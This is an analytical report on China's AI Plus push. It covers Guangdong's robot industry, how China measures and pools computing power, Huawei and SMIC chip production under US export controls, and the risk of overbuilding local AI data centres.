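Companies that build production lines have traditionally designed a different system for each customer. Yao Weibing, chairman of MINO, one such company in Guangzhou, thinks the industry can expand quickly only once it turns these one-off designs into standard modules. If he is right, much of the work of bringing AI into factories will be ordinary engineering, such as agreeing on parts and data formats.

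### What the four main cities do

Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Foshan and Dongguan have more than 80% of Guangdong's robot companies. Fu describes a rough division of labour among the four cities. The targets for Guangzhou and Dongguan come from GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals* (2026) and the Dongguan government's AI Plus plan of July 2026.

| City | Main role in robotics | Target |
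|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Motion control, humanoid robots and core parts | Over 1,200 companies in embodied AI and 100 billion yuan in related industries by 2027 |
| Guangzhou | Fitting industrial robots into car, ship and aircraft manufacturing | Over 90% penetration of new smart devices and agents by 2030 |
| Foshan | Robots for appliance, ceramics and textile factories | Over 20 billion yuan of intelligent robots and 200 billion yuan in related revenue (Fu gives no deadline) |
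| Dongguan | Building complete robots and putting them to use in industry | AI industry of over 100 billion yuan by 2028 and 150 billion by 2030 |

Dongguan also has the 90% goal for 2030, in almost the same words as the State Council.

In Foshan, the robot industry draws on suppliers from the older appliance industry. The appliance maker Midea, which bought the German robot company KUKA nearly ten years ago, runs a KUKA plant in the town of Beijiao. Robots there assemble other robots, and one comes off the line every 20 minutes. Nanfang Daily reports that annual capacity has grown from 10,000 to 33,000 robots and that more than 90% of core parts come from local suppliers. Many of these suppliers used to press metal, mould plastic or make motors for household appliances, so they could apply some of their existing skills to robot parts.

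### 80,000 humanoid robots a year

IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 19,000 of them in China (Li Pengfei, 2026, *从展台到产线*). Guangdong expects to make about a third of China's humanoids in 2026. That would be about 13,000 robots if shipments in the second half only matched the first, but shipments are rising fast, so the figure could be nearer 20,000. Guangdong would have to make four to six times as many in 2028.

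Local factories may well be able to build that many. IDC found that worldwide shipments more than quintupled in a year, and the supply chain for motors, sensors and joints already exists.

Finding buyers looks harder. Wu's department expects more than 3,000 humanoids to be working in Guangdong's factories by the end of 2026. Even if that number grew tenfold by 2028, most of a single year's output would have to go to other provinces, other kinds of customers or export markets. During the October 2026 holiday, robots in Guangdong poured tea and made coffee for tourists. Novelty jobs like these can support a few thousand sales, but probably not 80,000 a year.

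### Results so far

Guangdong's core AI industry grew by 40% in 2025 to more than 300 billion yuan, about a quarter of the national total, according to China Daily's *Guangdong to scale up future industry drive* (2026). Exports of industrial robots rose by 34%. The province seems to define the core AI industry as the industry ministry does, since 300 billion yuan is a quarter of the ministry's national figure of 1.2 trillion.

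There is less evidence about the companies that are supposed to use the technology. In 2026, more than 2,000 robots with embodied AI had gone into industrial settings by October, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of ordinary industrial robots Guangdong makes each year. Officials have helped more than 55,000 larger industrial firms go digital, equal to about 70% of the present total. But going digital can mean little more than new software for handling orders, so this figure is an upper limit on how many are ready for AI.

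One of Guangdong's best factories is a Gree plant in the city of Zhuhai, where an air conditioner comes off the line every 15 seconds. Gree has trained an AI model on more than 300,000 records to recognise faults by sound. It also designed the plant's roughly 2,000 robots itself, which very few manufacturers could do.

None of this had produced fast growth by the end of 2025. Guangdong's robot output rose by 31% that year, but the value added of its larger industrial firms rose by only 3%, and GDP by 3.9%. The government wants industrial growth of about 5.5% in 2026. Robot makers are a small part of Guangdong's industry and sell much of their output elsewhere, so they can grow quickly while the average local factory hardly changes.

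### Exports, wages and small firms

Guangdong depends heavily on foreign customers. In 2025 it exported 4.15 trillion yuan of machinery and electronics, 68.7% of its exports, which implies a total of about 6 trillion yuan. That is roughly 40% of GDP, although export sales and GDP are not strictly comparable. Meng told the congress that changes abroad were having a growing impact. AI can help an exporter cut costs or improve its products, but it cannot remove a tariff. The push for humanoid robots and other smart machines could make the province more dependent on foreign customers if Chinese customers don't buy enough of them.

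Labour is also becoming more expensive, which gives employers a good reason to automate. Disposable income per person rose by almost 31% in five years, and most of that income comes from wages. Over the same period, nearly 44 million migrant workers from other regions found stable jobs in Guangdong, according to Meng. If robots replace some of them, part of the loss will fall on families in poorer provinces, and Guangdong's figures won't include it.

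Small firms face the same rising costs with much less money to respond. At the June meeting, Yao said that many companies were struggling to upgrade and needed help with their particular problems more than large-scale spending. Guangdong plans to help them through "chain-based transformation", which means upgrading whole supply chains together. Gree, for example, says it will turn methods tested in its own plants into packages that others can copy. This may save a supplier money, but it may also make the supplier more dependent on its biggest customer.

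### What a poorer inland province could copy

Guangdong's supply chains are the hardest part to reproduce, as its own poorer regions show. The Pearl River Delta has 96% of the province's robot companies, and they pay 99.9% of the industry's taxes. The government has tried to spread industry beyond the delta. Over five years, 15 zones for relocated industry attracted 2,200 projects with 720 billion yuan of investment. A park in Zhanjiang, in the far west of the province, now makes robot dogs and security robots. But the robot industry has barely spread within Guangdong, so a province a thousand kilometres inland has little chance of attracting much of it.

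Even Chongqing, a strong inland manufacturing centre, is working on a smaller scale than Guangdong. Its AI plan aims for more than 250 billion yuan in the core industries of its "smart economy" by 2030. Guangdong's core AI industry was already larger than that in 2025, even though it was probably defined more narrowly.

The list of AI uses is much easier to copy. Drawing one up costs little, and it gives a factory manager something more concrete to consider than a penetration rate. An inland province could also start from products it already makes, as Guangdong is doing with toys, one of its traditional industries. Guangdong's toy plan sets 2027 targets of 100 billion yuan in revenue and a penetration rate of more than 30% for AI toys, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2027, the total operating income of the province's large-scale toy industry* (2025). Shantou, one of the three main centres, lies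 outside the Pearl River Delta.

A poor province would need to change the grants for finished projects, because its firms are less able to pay everything in advance. The government could pay part of the grant at the start and the rest when the system works. It could also save money by sending companies to a pilot base in a neighbouring province, as Xu and Pan advised.

If Yao's industry moves to standard modules, inland factories may gain more from Guangdong's products than from its policies. A tile maker in Jiangxi, the province to the north, could buy an inspection system that ceramics factories in Foshan had already tested, without needing a robot industry nearby.

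## Computing power and Chinese-made chips

Most of the AI in the plan has to run on specialised chips, and the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company that is not allowed to sell its most advanced products in China. The plan's response to the resulting shortage is to get more work out of the chips China already has and to make more and better chips at home. The chapters and boxes on these subjects set no target for computing power or for the share of chips made in China.

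### What the official total leaves out

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, which is the capacity of machines built for AI, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry and information technology, gave the figure. The machines would reach it only if every chip ran at full speed.

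Xinhua's report doesn't give the precision of the calculations, which greatly affects how many chips the total represents. A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the same chip can process them faster. By Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and its newer B300 does about 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. China's total could therefore mean 2.2 million H100s counted at 16 bits, or fewer than 150,000 B300s counted at 4 bits. The ministry's earlier totals used 16 bits, so the first reading is probably closer.

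The total also does not show how the chips are connected. A thousand H100s in one hall, linked by fast cables, add up to one EFLOPS, and so do enough older chips scattered across a hundred server rooms. Engineers could train a fairly large model on the first set, but the second would be useful only for many small jobs. The total does not separate Nvidia's chips from Chinese ones, or busy machines from idle ones, either.

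### A national network for computing power

The plan's main tool for using chips better is a national computing network. Box 7 describes a platform that would monitor computing power across the country and send work to machines with spare capacity, with common standards for pooling and connecting them. A university in Shanghai could then train a model on unused machines in Gansu, in the north-west, without knowing which company owned them.

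The network builds on "East Data, West Computing", a scheme the government launched in 2022 to move data processing out of the crowded east. Four of its eight national hubs serve the big urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and the other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Xin said that China had also set up more than 70 major "computing corridors" around the hubs, presumably fast data links.

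Distance adds little delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request from Shanghai takes roughly eight milliseconds to reach Guizhou. A chatbot user would not notice this delay, and it makes no difference to a training run that lasts weeks, but it could be too long for a system that controls fast machinery. The plan therefore lets suitable regions expand their own computing capacity "moderately" for work that needs a quick response.

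A harder problem is that computing power is much less interchangeable than electricity. A program written for Nvidia's chips will not run on Huawei's without changes. Splitting one training run between distant sites is also slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The network should work best when it sends a whole job to a single site with the right kind of chip.

The chips used to train the largest models need to be in one place. The plan commits the government only to studying whether to build very large clusters. This caution is understandable, since one cluster could take a large share of a year's supply of advanced chips, and a newer generation might overtake them before the cluster was finished. Companies are already going ahead. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according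 to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

### Moving companies to the cloud

Box 7 also includes a commitment to "actively develop public cloud services", which let customers rent computing power from a large provider such as Alibaba or Huawei. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets this as another way to save chips. She cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. State-owned enterprises and government agencies have usually preferred to keep their own servers, so many small data centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips.

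Cloud providers can reduce the number of idle chips by sharing them among companies. Suppose ten companies each own 100 chips. Each needs all 100 on its busiest day but only 30 on average, so 700 of the 1,000 chips are idle on average. If the companies' busiest days differ, a cloud provider might serve all ten with 500 chips and sell the use of the other 500 to someone else. Large providers also tend to have better engineers and software for keeping chips in use.

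Schaefer's percentages measure the use of cloud services, so they do not show that 72% of Chinese computing power goes to waste. A company with its own servers may run them day and night. The comparison does suggest that China has more room than the United States to save chips by sharing them. But state-owned enterprises had reasons for keeping their own machines, including control over sensitive data, and a statement in the five-year plan will not remove those reasons.

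### Pairing data centres with renewable power

The plan calls for coordinating the siting of data centres with "green electricity". The windy and sunny north and west already sometimes have more power than local customers can use, and it is cheaper to send data east than to build another long power line. In December 2023 the NDRC and other agencies set a goal for new data centres at the national hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025.

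China is in a strong position on electricity. It added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, compared with 55 gigawatts in 2021, according to Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum. If each of DeepSeek's 160,000 chips needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site would use 240 megawatts. Solar panels in China produce perhaps a seventh of their rated capacity on average, because of nights and clouds. At that rate, the panels added in 2025 would produce enough electricity over a year for nearly 190 such sites, though the data centres would still need storage or other power stations after dark.

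Plentiful electricity partly makes up for weaker chips, which need more power to do the same work. It is also one reason Chinese companies can consider linking huge numbers of these chips.

All these measures have a limit. If scheduling and cloud services doubled the average share of time that chips spend working, from 30% to 60%, the gain would equal doubling the country's stock of chips. A second doubling would be impossible, since no chip can work more than 100% of the time. Efficient open-weight models stretch the supply further, but demand has been growing much faster than these improvements can match. Schaefer thinks Beijing concentrates on efficiency because chipmaking has become an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. Schaefer may be underestimating the government's influence as a customer, which it is using heavily to help Chinese chipmakers.

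### The plan's wording on chips

Chapter 8 calls for an effort across the whole chain of production to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields, the first of which is integrated circuits. Box 3, on new industries, calls for new equipment and materials, high-performance processors, high-density memory and better manufacturing of advanced chips. These goals are in addition to the AI chips and basic software in Box 8.

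Some of the technologies in Box 3 are ways to improve chips without the most advanced factories. Two of these, 3D integration (stacking layers of circuits) and designs that put memory and processing in the same place, can make a chip faster without smaller transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. The box also calls for improving "mature" chips, the older types used in cars and household appliances. Foreign governments restrict these much less, and AI Plus needs many of them for robots, sensors and connected devices.

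Paul Triolo remarks in the same forum that the plan is less about one headline performance target than about strengthening every part of the system at once. This is sensible, because a good chip design is of little use without the factory, machines and memory to go with it. But it makes the promise hard to check, since an official in 2030 could call almost any progress in chipmaking a breakthrough.

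### Design

Chinese companies are strongest at designing chips. Huawei leads with its Ascend family, and many smaller firms compete with it, including Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950, and the next is the Ascend 960. According to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report on the company's September conference, a version of the 960 for training is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and a version for handling users' prompts is due in the third quarter.

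The table uses the makers' own specifications. Huawei's are from the roadmap that it announced in September 2025, and speeds are for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year of release | Trillion calculations a second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,000 | 144 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 2,000 | 288 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 4,000 | 288 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | about 2,000 | 141 GB |
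| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4,500–5,000 | 288 GB |

Judging by chip specifications, Huawei is about three years behind Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 960 should match the speed of Nvidia's H200 in 2027, and the Ascend 970 will still be slightly slower in 2028 than Nvidia's B300 was in 2025. The gap is wider at 4-bit precision, which companies increasingly use to run trained models. The Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion calculations a second at that precision, less than a seventh of the B300's speed.

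Specifications are only a rough guide to actual performance, which also depends on memory and software. According to Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, delivers an estimated 60% to 70% of the performance of an H100 when running language models. That is close to what the specifications suggest, though such estimates vary a lot with the model.

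Huawei is connecting more chips together and argues that fast connections can make up for weaker individual chips. The Straits Times reports that the company's SuperPod design will soon link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes a planned architecture of up to a million processors. The approach is technically sound, but it takes more chips to do the same work, and Huawei cannot get enough of them.

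### Manufacturing

Chip designers like Huawei and Biren mostly rely on foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), SMIC in Shanghai is China's only foundry able to make 7-nanometre-class chips. The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology more than measurements of the chip. Generations with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same area, and each transistor uses less power.

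TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, began producing 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018 and has since moved through 5 and 3 nanometres to 2. Its monthly 2-nanometre capacity is due to reach 100,000 wafers, the round slices of silicon on which factories print chips, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). SMIC is therefore three generations behind, and its advanced lines are in short supply. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this limited capacity is a more immediate problem for China than a lack of design skill.

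Huawei does not publish its chip output, so the total is hard to determine. Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the Ascend 910C contains two. At two dies per chip, the plan would yield up to about 800,000 chips, and DeepSeek's order alone would take a fifth of that number. Huawei has since raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components, so supply evidently fell well short of demand in 2026.

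A foundry can raise its output without new machines by improving its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 80 large chips and 30% of them work, the foundry gets 24 working chips. At a yield of 60%, it gets 48 from the same wafer and machines. Yields usually rise with experience, so SMIC has good reason to keep its 7-nanometre lines busy even while most of the chips fail.

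SMIC's financial results are easier to find, but they don't show whether it made more AI processors. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% coming from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. However, the AI-related products that beat the company's expectations were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These go into the equipment around an AI processor, and a foundry can make them with older technology.

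Zhao Haijun, one of SMIC's two chief executives, expects the supply of AI chips to stay tight through 2027. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026) reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive. At that pace, a machine that SMIC orders in December 2026 would arrive in December 2028 or later, and would still need months of adjustment. Most of the capacity that Chinese foundries can add in the first half of the plan will have to come from equipment they already own or have on order.

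### Lithography equipment

The most difficult machines to replace are those for lithography, which uses light to project the pattern of the circuits onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

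SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. To print lines finer than this light would normally allow, it splits the pattern into several parts and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the method is slow and spoils more chips. Foundries can use it to go somewhat beyond 7 nanometres, but each new generation requires more passes and costs more.

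China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If 2030 is right, the plan period will end before the machine can make many chips. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to large-scale production, although a follower that knows a design works can move faster.

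American lawmakers want to tighten the limits on equipment further. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), one Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The proposal could matter more to SMIC than any rule about Nvidia, because the company depends on foreign suppliers for new machines, spare parts and repairs.

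### Memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so fast memory is nearly as important as fast calculation. The best type is high-bandwidth memory, in which manufacturers stack several memory chips and place them right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. American export controls have cut Chinese AI chipmakers off from the three companies' latest products.

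The Ascend 950 family is Huawei's first to use memory of its own design. The 950DT has the faster version, which makes it better suited to running demanding models. This is real progress, but its value depends on how many chips can be made, and The Straits Times notes that Huawei has revealed little about production. Memory is also scarce outside China. Zhao does not expect supply to catch up with demand until the middle or end of 2028, so Chinese buyers could not count on plentiful memory even if Washington lifted the controls now.

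### Software

Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, for almost 20 years. Most AI tools are written for it, and most AI engineers learned the job using it. A company that switches to Huawei's chips must rewrite some of its programs and debug them again. This is why Box 8 mentions basic software in the same sentence as AI chips. Chapter 12 also calls for developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications to work together.

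This cooperation has gone furthest in running finished models. DeepSeek released a model tailored to Huawei's chips in 2026, and Guo Ping, a senior Huawei executive, told new employees in September that the company's goal was for Ascend chips to run every AI model in the world. Running a model is easier than training one because, if one chip fails, the operator can restart a single answer.

Training a model is much more vulnerable to faults than running one, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest. The Straits Times reports that frontier Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese ones to run them. The training version of the Ascend 960 will be an important test of self-reliance. If a leading laboratory trains its main model on it from start to finish, that would be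 better evidence than the chip's specifications.

### US export controls up to November 2026

The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has expanded them since, with several reversals. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later in 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful. The chips had to pass through the United States first so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

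Very few of these chips reached China at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Washington was not the main obstacle. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

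Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips. By August it had begun to grant import licences case by case, and the first deliveries went to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The Chinese government apparently wanted its companies to have some good chips without giving up the home market to Nvidia.

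The trade then grew quickly, and in its third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

In the same week, the US Commerce Department closed another route by which Chinese companies obtained computing power. They could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, because the controls covered where the chips went but not who used them over the internet. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

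Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out the details:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
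- **Five more countries.** Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because American officials think that the chips might end up in China. American companies' own data centres there are exempt.
- **Foreign foundries.** A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from an approved designer. The rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise.

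The threshold for "significant" is low, at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, added up across all the chips. An H200 scores about 16,000 (2,000 times 8), so about 750 of them would reach the threshold. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a leading model. The rule counts linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings.

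Chinese and American rules now work together against Chinese companies. Beijing wanted most of the H200s kept abroad, and Washington now restricts what Chinese companies can do with advanced chips abroad. The rule on foundries should also push more Chinese chip designers towards SMIC, where the queue is already long. It is unclear how strictly officials will enforce all this, because the rule is open to public comment until January 2027 and relations between the two governments have shifted several times.

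### Incentives to buy Chinese chips

Beijing supports its chipmakers mainly by giving them customers. In the plan, it promises more government purchasing of "independently innovated products", which means products based on Chinese technology. It also promises to improve an existing policy that reduces the risk for the first buyers of new equipment and software. First customers are useful to a chipmaker because they find faults that laboratory tests miss.

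Other measures are firmer than anything in the plan. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The case-by-case licences for the H200 have a similar effect on private companies, because those that want Nvidia chips have a reason to show officials that they also buy Chinese ones.

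In the same month, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had also cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. According to the newspaper, these chips need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. If a data centre uses 40% more electricity and pays half the price, its bill is 70% of what it would have been with Nvidia chips. A discount that large more than offsets the extra electricity use, at the expense of the local budget or the power company. It does not reduce the cost of rewriting software, which is probably the bigger worry for many companies.

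These incentives seem to be working, at least in raising sales. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim rests on Huawei's own data, and the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to establish. It is still plausible, because Nvidia could hardly sell anything in China for most of the year.

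### Whether the controls have sped up self-reliance

Critics of the controls argue that they have helped Chinese chipmakers. While Nvidia sold freely in China, few companies had a reason to try a slower chip with unfamiliar software, but now they have little choice. Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart. SMIC can charge more to customers who cannot go to TSMC. Observers quoted in the Global Times call the shift to Chinese chips "irreversible", whether or not Washington relaxes its rules.

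Those who make this case often have an interest in it. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that it would be a "disservice" to the United States to give up the market. Chinese state media would like Americans to believe that the controls are pointless. Biren's growth started from a base of only about $9 million. Beijing had been putting public money into chips since well before 2022, so some of the progress would have come without the controls.

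The evidence that the controls still hurt is stronger. Buyers are paying 60% more for Huawei's best available chip. Leading laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia hardware, and smugglers still bring in modest quantities of its newest chips, which would make little sense if Huawei sold an equal product. The loss of the H200 is also substantial. $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s at about $30,000 each, an amount Nvidia delivered in three months. By the makers' specifications, they would match the computing power of the 160,000 Huawei chips at DeepSeek's planned data centre.

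Both sides can point to real effects because the United States restricts sales of both chips and the equipment used to make them. The chip limits leave a large market to Huawei and its Chinese rivals, giving them revenue and customer feedback. The equipment limits reduce the number and quality of chips SMIC can make for them. So far the equipment limits have had the stronger effect. Chinese companies have a bigger share of the market, but the country has less computing power than it would have had with free trade.

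That balance could change if Chinese engineers get an EUV machine working by 2028, which nobody can rule out. Years of guaranteed demand would have left strong companies ready to use it. Supporters of the controls would answer that a delay of several years matters a great deal while AI is advancing so fast. Their argument depends less on whether China eventually catches up than on how much the leading countries can do with their advantage in the meantime.

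The shortage affects some parts of AI Plus much more than others. A camera system that checks car doors for scratches can run on a modest chip, which Chinese firms can make in large numbers. AI agents that handle a company's orders all day need far more computing power, and businesses' use of language models has been growing almost twentyfold a year. The plan promises cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies, but this will require subsidies while chip prices are rising by 60%.

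## The risk that local governments build too much

In June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centres operating and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to the National Data Administration. Many of the finished centres had few customers, even though the country was short of advanced AI chips. Critics see another case of Chinese overcapacity, after solar panels and electric cars.

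An industry has overcapacity when it can produce more than customers will buy at a price that covers its full costs, and this is likely to last. A half-empty data centre does not prove overcapacity, because a centre usually takes two or three years to build, and a sensible investor plans for future customers and expects some empty space at the start. A centre can also stand empty because it is too far from its customers or has chips they don't want. Rising demand should fill a centre that was built early, but it may do little for one with unsuitable chips.

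### From national priority to local building boom

The usual explanation of Chinese overcapacity starts with a national priority. Local leaders adopt it and compete for projects by offering cheap land and credit. Many places build the same thing, and prices collapse.

AI data centres fit the beginning of this pattern well. A research institute at the news group Yicai found that 119 cities named AI in their five-year plans and 113 named chips, according to *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. Each figure is about 40% of China's 293 prefecture-level cities. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* quotes Xi himself complaining about this at a Party meeting, where he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

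Competition for projects has reached towns and counties. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports a 100 billion yuan data and computing park planned for an island in Shatian, a town in Dongguan. That is two-thirds of Dongguan's 2030 target for the size of its whole AI industry. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre.

Saige Dadao blames overbuilding on how superiors judge local officials. The superiors look at investment, server racks and rated computing power, while a company cares about hours sold and the cost of each answer from a model. Beijing's goal is a secure supply of computing power, which is hard to show in a report. A new server hall is much easier to count and publicize.

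Funding has been easy to get. In the first quarter of 2025, planned investment in 128 projects totalled more than 430 billion yuan, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another Huxiu commentary. Local governments helped with construction subsidies, lower rents and tax breaks. In September 2026 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 300 billion yuan in finance for 100 major centres over the plan period.

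However, announced totals greatly exaggerate what governments spend, because they include private money and several years of spending, and some of the projects will never go ahead. A Reuters review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in such centres in 2024 and 12.4 billion in roughly the first half of 2025.

The debt usually falls on local financing companies, which borrow on behalf of local governments and already owe a lot. Finance Minister Lan Fo'an put local governments' hidden debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. Borrowing the whole 430 billion would have added only 3%. Data centres are a small part of local government debt nationwide, but they can be a serious burden on a poor province. Guizhou, one of the most indebted, has yet to make a profit from its data centres despite large subsidies, according to The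 Strategist. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* reports that Guizhou was still attracting new ones in August 2026.

Some local governments have reconsidered projects. Reuters counted 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. In early 2026 a computing centre in Guangzhou ran out of money and stopped work. But overall building has not slowed. TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) found that the number and total value of data-centre contracts above 100 million yuan both rose by more than 18% in the first seven months of 2026.

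Prices have collapsed only at the bottom of the market. Guo (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centres with fewer than 500 chips are in a price war and mostly lose money. At the top of the market, Huawei has raised its prices, and Guo writes that some advanced chips are worth 70% of their original price after five years. A general glut would have lowered these prices too.

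### What a utilisation rate of 30% means

Estimates of utilisation at Chinese AI data centres cluster around 30%. *警惕算力泡沫* reports a formula for this figure that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gave at an industry conference in 2026. Chips carry on average about half of a full load and run at about 60% of their specified speed, and multiplying the two gives 30%. The article concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted on idle machines. By Zhang's formula, though, only about half of the capacity lacks work. The rest of the loss comes from machines running slowly, so even a fully loaded centre would reach only about 60%.

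CAICT gives a slightly higher figure, estimating that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8%. This estimate probably leaves out much of the country's computing power. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours. The official total for June 2025 was about 790 EFLOPS, calculated from the 177% growth that Xinhua reports for the following year. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 790,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or more if the chips are weaker. If the uncounted chips belong mostly to the big internet companies, which keep theirs busy, the national utilization rate is higher than 36.8%.

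The most alarming estimate is that up to 80% of new capacity is idle. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats this figure from MIT Technology Review, which took it from Chinese publications. A JPMorgan report gives a similar figure, but the news site Guancha (2026) objects in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* that it mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres.

Guancha also describes a particularly bad case, a centre in western China planned for about 1,000 chips. Less than half of its racks have equipment in them, and the installed servers are less than 30% used, so under 15% of the planned capacity is in use. The centre costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. That would be about 3.4 yuan per chip-hour if all 1,000 chips ran all year, but at 15% use it is about 23 yuan. A competitor with a busy centre could charge far less.

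### Which centres are empty

A Securities Times investigation, *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026), found the emptiest centres among those built by local state-owned companies. These companies have no AI business of their own to use the machines, and many built data centres first and looked for tenants later, as they would with an office block. By Guo's figures, state telecoms operators are profitable overall, and the public cloud companies are nearly profitable.

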